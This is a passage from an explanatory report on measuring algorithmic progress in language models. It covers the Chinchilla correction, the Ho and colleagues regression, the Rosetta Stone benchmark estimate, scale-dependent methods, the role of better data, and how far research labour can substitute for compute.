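Developers soon reduced the result to a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, though as of 2026 many deliberately exceed it. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but a developer with many users may prefer to use extra training compute on a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A measure based only on training compute would make that choice look inefficient.

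### What the correction was worth, and what it cost to find

The Chinchilla correction is algorithmic progress in the sense used here, even though it requires no change to the network. Ho and colleagues estimated the saving by taking the lowest loss a developer could reach by following the 2020 advice and calculating how much compute would reach the same loss with the 2022 split. The gain grew with the size of the run, from 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 to fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

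Finding the mistake took a lot of compute. The valley experiments used up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP each, about half a percent of Gopher's training compute, and the confirming run used as much as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 study had gone wrong partly because many of its models had fewer than 100 million parameters. They also blamed its fixed-length learning-rate schedule, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary.

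However, later work suggests that much smaller experiments could have exposed the problem. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. The embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. Pearce and Song trained five models of under 5 million parameters each. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Their largest run took about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, some forty million times less than Gopher.

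But Pearce and Song knew which answer they were looking for. Kaplan and colleagues had sensibly left out the embeddings because the trend lines were much cleaner without them. Small models alone gave them little reason to suspect that the cleaner trend would mislead them about large ones. So although the correction took little compute to explain in 2024, researchers had needed larger models to discover the problem in 2022.

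### The regression of Ho and colleagues

In 2024 Ho and colleagues tried to divide the credit for eleven years of progress in language models between compute and algorithms. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers, with published results on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They tested 25 of the models themselves. They needed each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and had all four for 231 models. Because results from the same paper tend to be alike, they then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50.

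They took the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues and let its two shrinking terms also shrink with time:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) · e^(−qt)

N, D and E mean the same as before, t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which methods improve. If q is positive, a model trained on the same amount of text in a later year has a lower loss, as though it had seen more text. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version they set E to zero, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

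As methods improve, the amount of training text, D, can fall at a rate of q/β a year without changing the data term, so the text required halves every (β/q) × ln 2 years. With the preprint's estimates of β = 0.040 and q = 0.036, that is 0.77 years, or about 9 months. For the number of parameters, N, the estimates are α = 0.068 and p = 0.004, so the halving time is almost 12 years. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96 a year. The compute required therefore halves every ln 2/0.96 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to many resampled versions of the data and reported a median of 8.4 months.

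Nearly all the measured progress thus appears as better use of text, but the data are too weak to establish this. Neither p nor q differs reliably from zero by itself, and resampled fits with a larger value for one have a smaller value for the other. Only their combined effect on compute is reasonably stable. The equation also can't separate gains from choosing better text and gains from methods that learn more from the same text. Longer contexts, which let a model use more of the preceding text, account for some of the gain too. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

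The preprint and the conference version both give a headline of about 8 months, but with very different ranges.

| Version | Preferred equation | Several equations pooled | Headline range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 5–14 months, 95% interval |
| Conference | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) | 2–22 months, 90% interval |

The preprint's 95 percent interval came from one preferred equation. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues also included the disagreement between equations. This made the range much wider, even though they reported a 90 percent interval, which would normally be narrower. The wider range better reflects the uncertainty, since nobody knows which equation is right.

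### From a halving time to a 22,000-fold gain

If the compute required halves every 8 months, methods became about 2.83 times as efficient each year (2^(12/8)). The preprint's range runs from 5 months, which gives a yearly factor of 5.3, to 14 months, which gives 1.8. A halving time of 22 months gives a factor under 1.5. A halving time of 2 months would give 64, but Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about the fastest values.

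Differences in the halving time compound into much larger differences in the total gain. The paper's most quoted figure is that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. That gain requires 14.4 doublings, which at 8 months each would take 9.6 years, slightly longer than the nine-year period. The conference version's pooled estimate of 7.5 months fits almost exactly. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives only about a 7,400-fold gain, while 6.1 months gives about 214,000-fold. The preprint's range of 5 to 14 months gives anything from 3 million-fold down to 200-fold.

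The number is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues didn't observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, which isn't surprising because few early researchers trained language models with much compute. They also warned that nobody had shown that modern methods could make a tiny model perform like a huge one.

Over the same period, training compute grew about a million-fold, by the study's estimate. Multiplying this by the gain from algorithms gives 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, their shares can be compared by counting doublings. Compute supplied about 20 and algorithms about 14, so compute gets 58 percent of the credit. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the study, described the contribution of algorithms as roughly half that of compute, but on these numbers it was closer to 70 percent.

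Ho and colleagues also divided the credit in a way that depends less on extrapolation. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could arrive. Suppose a model scores 100 on some measure of error. More compute alone would bring it down to 40, better methods alone to 70, and both together to 30. If compute comes first, it gets credit for 60 points and methods for 10. If methods come first, they get 30 and compute gets 40. Averaging gives compute 50 points and methods 20. (The numbers are invented.)

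By this accounting, growth in models and data explained 60 to 95 percent of the improvement between pairs of well-known models, and algorithms explained 5 to 40 percent. The share from algorithms fell over time. In the preprint, it was about 41 percent for the step from a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that takes in text one token at a time, to an improved version from 2016, and 7 percent for the step from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so the share probably fell because developers began to spend far more on compute.

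### The Transformer and Chinchilla in months of progress

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor to the equation that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same proportion. Their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models. The factor was 4.6 percent, equivalent to about 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 46. The conference version gives 9.6 times. At one halving every 8 months, a 7.2-fold gain takes 23 months, so the Transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress. The Chinchilla correction, a two- to fourfold gain for the large models of the time, was worth 8 to 16 months.

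The Transformer figure may be too low because, as Ho and colleagues note, the Transformer may have made it practical to use much more compute. If so, some of the gain credited to compute would not have been possible without the Transformer. Shapley values divide such a joint effect fairly, but they don't measure what compute spending would have been if nobody had invented the Transformer.

### When better methods and more compute arrive together

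The estimate's main weakness is that methods and compute improved at the same time. If every model from 2015 were small and every model from 2023 large, a regression could attribute all the progress to the date or all of it to compute and fit equally well. Only models that break this pattern, such as a small model from 2023, make it possible to separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their list of limitations.

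Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that even these exceptions can mislead. Under the 2024 equation, all developers in a given year have equally good methods, so a leading company and a university group differ only in resources. But some developers have better methods than others, and developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

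The regression can underestimate or overestimate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of methods to data, and the estimate is too low. But a company with better methods may be able to lead the market with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one. The regression then understates the effect of data and attributes the difference to the passing of time, so the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes, with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

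Whitfill suspects the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that keep methods fixed, the exponent β on data is about 0.37, while the regression gave 0.04. The rate of progress is q divided by β, so using the experimental value would cut the estimate to about a ninth. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

A full ninefold correction is hard to believe. It applies to the growth rate, so it would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years and shrink the 22,000-fold total to about threefold. The Chinchilla correction alone produced a gain of that size at large scale, and Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in machine translation by direct comparison. Ho and colleagues also checked their regression against pairs of models that reached about the same loss at different dates. This method gave a halving time for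 the required compute of 6 to 15 months in the preprint and 12 to 17 months in the conference version. These checks use few models, but they suggest that the true rate is somewhat slower than the headline rate, not nine times slower.

The two exponents also come from different equations. The equation behind the experimental value includes E, the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, and the other omits it. Without E, a single exponent has to describe the whole loss, and it tends to come out smaller. Pearce and Song found that the same omission helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues reported such a low exponent for compute. However, Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they put E back in, although their data barely constrain it. They preferred to explain the gap by the limited range of their models, most of which used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP.

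Even so, the answer depends heavily on one poorly measured slope. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the methods and the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues have since used this approach, with some extrapolation, to account for 6,930-fold of the gain.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate of December 2025

The 2024 study ends with models from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and it measures only how well models predict text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used test scores instead. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, or by half every 4.6 months.

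AI models are hard to compare over long periods, because a test that challenges one generation is often too easy for the next. The Rosetta Stone method can put models that took different tests on one scale if enough of them took some of the same tests. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a test rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 2.65 for GPT-5.

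They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute with the methods held fixed, and b is the quality of the methods. Because compute, methods and data all improved together, k was estimated only within families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in size. The three families with enough data were Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 5.9, so a year of better methods raised capability about as much as using six times the compute.

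The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain at all to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Other choices move the result as well:

| How they estimated the gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Main method | 6 |
| Main method, including models distilled from others | 5 |
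| Slope k taken from all models instead of families | 2.7 |
| One regression on date and compute together | 20 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 2 to 400, median about 10 |

The 2.7 figure is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute. Comparing two models directly can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

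The difference between 2.83 and six is therefore well within the error of either study, and may not mean that progress has sped up. But there is reason to expect a higher number from test scores, because they reflect training after pretraining, which the 2024 study left out, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The same analysis found that the capability of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 a year, up from 0.35. Some of the apparent gain may also come from compute that the calculation leaves out. It counts only the final training run, and a developer may have used much more compute to generate training data with other models.

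The newer estimate also changes the division of credit. Leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 at constant compute. That gives methods slightly over half the credit, compared with the 42 percent obtained by counting doublings in the 2024 study. But the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

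Other estimates agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 8-month halving next to a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). *The Price of Progress* starts from what users pay to run a model at a given level of performance and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Running costs can fall while training compute rises, as when a developer trains a small model for far longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

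Both the 2024 regression and the Rosetta Stone calculation assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. In the Rosetta Stone calculation, methods can therefore raise b but never change k. The Chinchilla correction violates this assumption because it saved proportionally more compute in larger runs. Ho and colleagues wanted to test how much this matters, but they had too few leading models with widely different amounts of training compute.

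## Methods that pay off only with more compute, 2025–2026

Researchers have to train models of several sizes with both the old and new methods to find out whether the new one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Two groups did this in 2025, using models far smaller than any commercial one. Both concluded that the most valuable methods save proportionally more compute in larger runs, but how much more is far less certain.

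### Sorting methods by the compute they need

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago compare each new method with its predecessor at two levels of compute. They call a method compute-independent if the gain is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent (others say scale-dependent) if the gain is small or negative at the lower level and large at the higher one.

They sorted seven methods this way, mostly using the papers that introduced them. Their estimate for the Transformer, for example, comes from machine translation. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a basic Transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10^18, or 23 times less.

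They also ran experiments with nanoGPT, an open-source program for training small copies of GPT-2. They added methods to models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and trained each version for 50,000 steps. The measured gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the new version needed to reach the plain model's final loss. If the new version never reached that loss, they compared the two at the lowest loss it did reach.

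| Method | What it does | Class | Gain from earlier papers | Measured gain, 50 million | Measured gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates every token to all earlier ones | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Runs only part of the network for each token | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to a selection of earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
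| Multi-query attention | Shares stored information to save memory | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary encoding | Marks the position of each token | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers in the network in a stable range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces slow transfers to and from memory | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

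The experiments support the classification only weakly. The two compute-dependent methods hurt performance in the small model and made little difference in the larger one, which is the expected direction. But the large gains in the table all come from earlier papers, and no model in this study was big enough to reproduce them. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so their benefit was not independent of compute. Each run was only about a twelfth as long as a full-size nanoGPT model needs, so some of the gains may reflect faster early learning rather than better final performance.

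The figures for the larger model also appear to contain an error. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 and multi-query attention 3.535, while the plain model's best was 3.542, so by the study's definition both gains should be at least 1. Correcting this would strengthen the case that sparse attention's benefit depends on compute, because it would then hurt the smaller model and help the larger one.

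Measuring gains in FLOP also misses much of the value of some methods. FlashAttention saved no FLOP in the larger model, but it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention does little for training, but its inventor reported that it made text generation about 12 times faster.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, a co-author of the study, guesses that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, but doesn't show how he calculated that figure. If the gains from earlier papers multiply and we count them in doublings, the compute-dependent share is a little under 90 percent.

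### Undoing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, tried to find which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with its older version, retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A loss of 5.3 is poor, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

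Most of the gains were modest. Normalising the numbers before each main step of the network, rather than after it, saved the most, with a gain of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler optimiser. Rotary encoding gave 1.44, and SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17. The choice between three common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5 percent. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare several methods. This is a reason to discount the published gains that Sanderson and colleagues collected.

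The combined gains were also smaller than expected. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but they measured a 7.9-fold improvement.

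The proposed explanation is that parts designed for each other work badly when separated. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a complete Model T, so swapping in the old engine would exaggerate how much the new one contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9, but both figures remain well below the products.

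Gundlach and colleagues then included rough estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Why a steeper curve makes the gain grow

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a compressed memory of earlier tokens, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. To see how the difference changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, using the same tokeniser. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at about 10^15 FLOP to 29-fold near the top of the tested range, around 10^17 FLOP.

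This happens when the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose that the part of the loss that scaling can reduce is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. A model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with compute C′ when

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

The gain is C divided by C′:

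gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, 1 − α/β is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale and the new method shifts the curve without changing its slope. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute as long as both formulas hold.

Take exponents of 0.06 for the old method and 0.08 for the new one, and suppose they are equally good at 10^14 FLOP. Then α/β is 0.75 and the gain grows as C^0.25:

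| Compute with the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^14 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^17 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 10^20 | 100 |
| 10^26 | 10^23 | 1,000 |

A researcher who tested the new method only at 10^14 FLOP would think it worthless. The method is the same in every row of the table, and only the amount of compute changes.

Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, or about 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in C. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to 0.093 that they treated the four later refinements as scale-independent.

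### Extrapolating to the models of 2023

Extending the curves to the 2023 scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers that follow the 2020 advice on model size. Correcting the split between model size and data, as Chinchilla did, multiplies the gain by 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this factor from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, without training new models. Scale-independent improvements multiply the gain by another 2.6, which seems to combine the measured factor of 1.33 with the assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. The total gain is about 3,360-fold.

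On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this total, and the move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72 percent. The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930, which still appears in Gundlach and colleagues' conference abstract. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, small inventions missing from the list, or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

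Small developers gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement over about a decade may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, illustrates the difference with numbers from the study's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose training compute grew with the largest runs, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

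The extrapolation covers roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute, so small errors in the slopes matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction, a shift of only about 0.006. When they kept the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they left the other constants unchanged, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer match the measured losses. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain.

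The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. A bigger worry is that the LSTM may not have had a fair chance. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, and better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper. Similarly, researchers thought for years that the simple optimiser was much worse for Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap. However, Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design, and they tried a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse.

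Earlier evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers, and a machine translation study that found little difference between several designs, including a mixture of the two. Their own models all processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments could not measure the Transformer's advantage on long documents.

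They may also have underestimated scale dependence by giving mixture of experts a fixed gain of 2. Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20.

None of this covers reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks its benefits probably grow with scale too, because a developer can reward successes only if the model sometimes succeeds. But nobody has published a curve relating training compute to the gain from reinforcement learning, and such a curve seems hard to measure because each model has already gone through several other stages of training.

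### Progress of 63 percent a year, or none

If a gain grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last but the same methods. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but the gain over dense Transformers, which run the whole network for every token, stays at twofold, so yearly progress by that measure is zero.

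Both numbers are correct. An LSTM would fall further behind each year because it gains less from each increase in compute, but a developer who stopped using LSTMs years ago gets nothing new from that. In the example above, suppose a company takes six years to move from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP with the new method. Its gain over the old method rises from 10 to 100, or 47 percent a year, even if its researchers do no work in that time.

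It is less clear how badly this affects the regression by Ho and colleagues. They did not use one old method as a reference, and comparing models from different years at equal compute would avoid the problem. But they had few models that could be compared this way, and their equation assumed equal savings at every scale. Epoch AI, where Ho works, now accepts that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of methods that pay off only with more compute.

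The number also affects what a government can expect from published research. If progress were a steady threefold a year at every scale, a country with modest data centres could wait three years and do with the same chips what now takes 27 times as many. Waiting will bring much less if most of the gain comes from one change of architecture that everybody has already adopted. Another discovery of that size might still bring a lot, but the trend does not guarantee one.

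### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset throughout, so their experiments can't show the contribution of better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

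Better data brought a 12-fold gain over the period, and better models brought a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain. The two hardly interacted, since adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

The 2019 collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people building public collections were using crawls of the whole web and training separate models to predict which pages would improve a language model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error.

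The result probably overstates the importance of data for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful selection, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Filtering would then become less useful with scale, whereas the Transformer becomes more useful. The tests may also exaggerate the importance of data, since pages chosen for their educational value are likely to help with exam-style questions.

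But the 3.7-fold figure probably understates the value of the model improvements. Patel and Han argue that these improvements mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and some calculations become too slow to be practical, and much research on model design aims to remove these obstacles. Such a fix shows no gain at 10^19 FLOP, where the obstacle doesn't exist, but a run of 10^25 FLOP might fail completely without it. That would make compute and methods complements in the strict sense.

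Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar estimate by a looser method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. The rest is a mixture of things that people often count together. Some changes let models handle longer texts, and their value is hard to quantify. Better data and human feedback also help, though feedback changes what a model does more than how efficiently it learns.

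Engineers also constantly adapt training to particular chips. Byrnes argues that this work can't sustain an exponential trend, because no chip can run at more than 100 percent of its capacity. Counting it as algorithmic progress can also double-count gains. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation might drop from 60 to 40 percent because the chips must communicate more. Bringing it back to 60 percent is valuable, but crediting the engineers with a 1.5-fold gain while also counting all the new chips at full value inflates the total. Byrnes suspects that this explains part of Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain.

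As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests splitting the 600 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. These are guesses, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models. However, the factors for learning methods and data are fairly close to the 3.7 and 12 that Patel and Han measured seven months later.

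### Are recent measurements inflated?

Scale dependence also affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster while the number of chips stays about the same. Many of these forecasts divide the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and predict that progress will accelerate if the ratio is high enough. The objection is that growing training runs contributed to past gains, and this contribution would end if compute stopped growing.

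Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agreed in November 2026 that the objection is right in principle, but argued that its effect is probably small because AI companies seem to measure their progress every few months or every year. They therefore compare this year's methods with last year's rather than with LSTMs.

Davidson gives a calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It looks at the scaling curve for its 2025 methods and finds that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to do as well:

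10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

Some of this may come from having tripled the compute. To remove that part, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. It then asks how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match this smaller model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is

(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

Growth rates enter the ratio as logarithms, so correcting 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the rate by about a quarter. This would hardly matter to a forecast whose original ratio was far above the threshold, but it could reverse the conclusion if the ratio was close to it.

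The exponents measured by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough check. When it is the new method's compute that grows, the gain rises in proportion to that compute raised to the power β/α − 1. This power is 0.39 for the step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, so tripling the compute inflates the gain by a factor of about 1.5. For the step from the retro Transformer to the modern one, the power is 0.045 and the inflation is only about 5 percent. Davidson's example lies between the two, at about 33 percent. Most years bring refinements rather than a new architecture, which supports the view that yearly measurements are only slightly inflated. But estimates that span a decade, including the 22,000-fold gain, could be inflated more.

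Even with the measurement corrected, it remains unclear whether researchers could keep finding new methods with a fixed stock of chips. Josephson argues that companies with a lot of compute have an advantage because the most valuable methods can look useless in small tests. Davidson had earlier suggested that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and pointed out that progress did not slow down as the largest runs became too expensive to repeat often. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, more than most outsiders can get.

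The LSTM experiments give Davidson some support. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which are GPUs from 2017, and the difference in slope was already visible. But they knew which two designs to compare, and someone searching among hundreds of unproven ideas would have to run such experiments for each one.

Forethought draws two policy conclusions. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on methods, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, the compute limit alone would hold back progress for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Other proposals would let training runs keep growing while slowing the discovery of new methods. Forethought expects these to work badly,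 because a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as runs get larger. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, and somebody would probably stumble on it.

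## Whether more researchers can make up for less compute, 2025–2026

Running a scale-dependent method takes a very large cluster, but the size of that cluster is a poor guide to how much compute researchers need to find the method. Researchers usually can't predict from theory whether a change to a network will lower the loss. They have to train one model with the change and one without, preferably at several sizes, and many changes don't help. If a company's final training run takes 10^26 FLOP and each comparison takes two runs at a thousandth of that size, 500 comparisons use as much compute as the final run.

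Denain and Wu (2026) write in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use research compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

Research labour can save some of this compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if AI systems supplied abundant research labour. The researchers expected experiments to remain a bottleneck, but thought that better experimental design, better choice of projects and smaller test runs could yield far more insight from the same chips. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

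### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output per year, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are perfect substitutes at ρ = 1. The elasticity is 1 at ρ = 0, and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one limits output.

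Suppose a company today has K = 1 and L = 1, so that Y = 1, and the two inputs have equal weight. It keeps its chips and hires without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and only the compute term remains:

maximum Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83), the maximum is 0.5^(−5) = 32. At ρ = −0.4 (an elasticity of 0.71), it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output, ρ = −0.4 | Output, ρ = −0.2 | Output, ρ = 0 |
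|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
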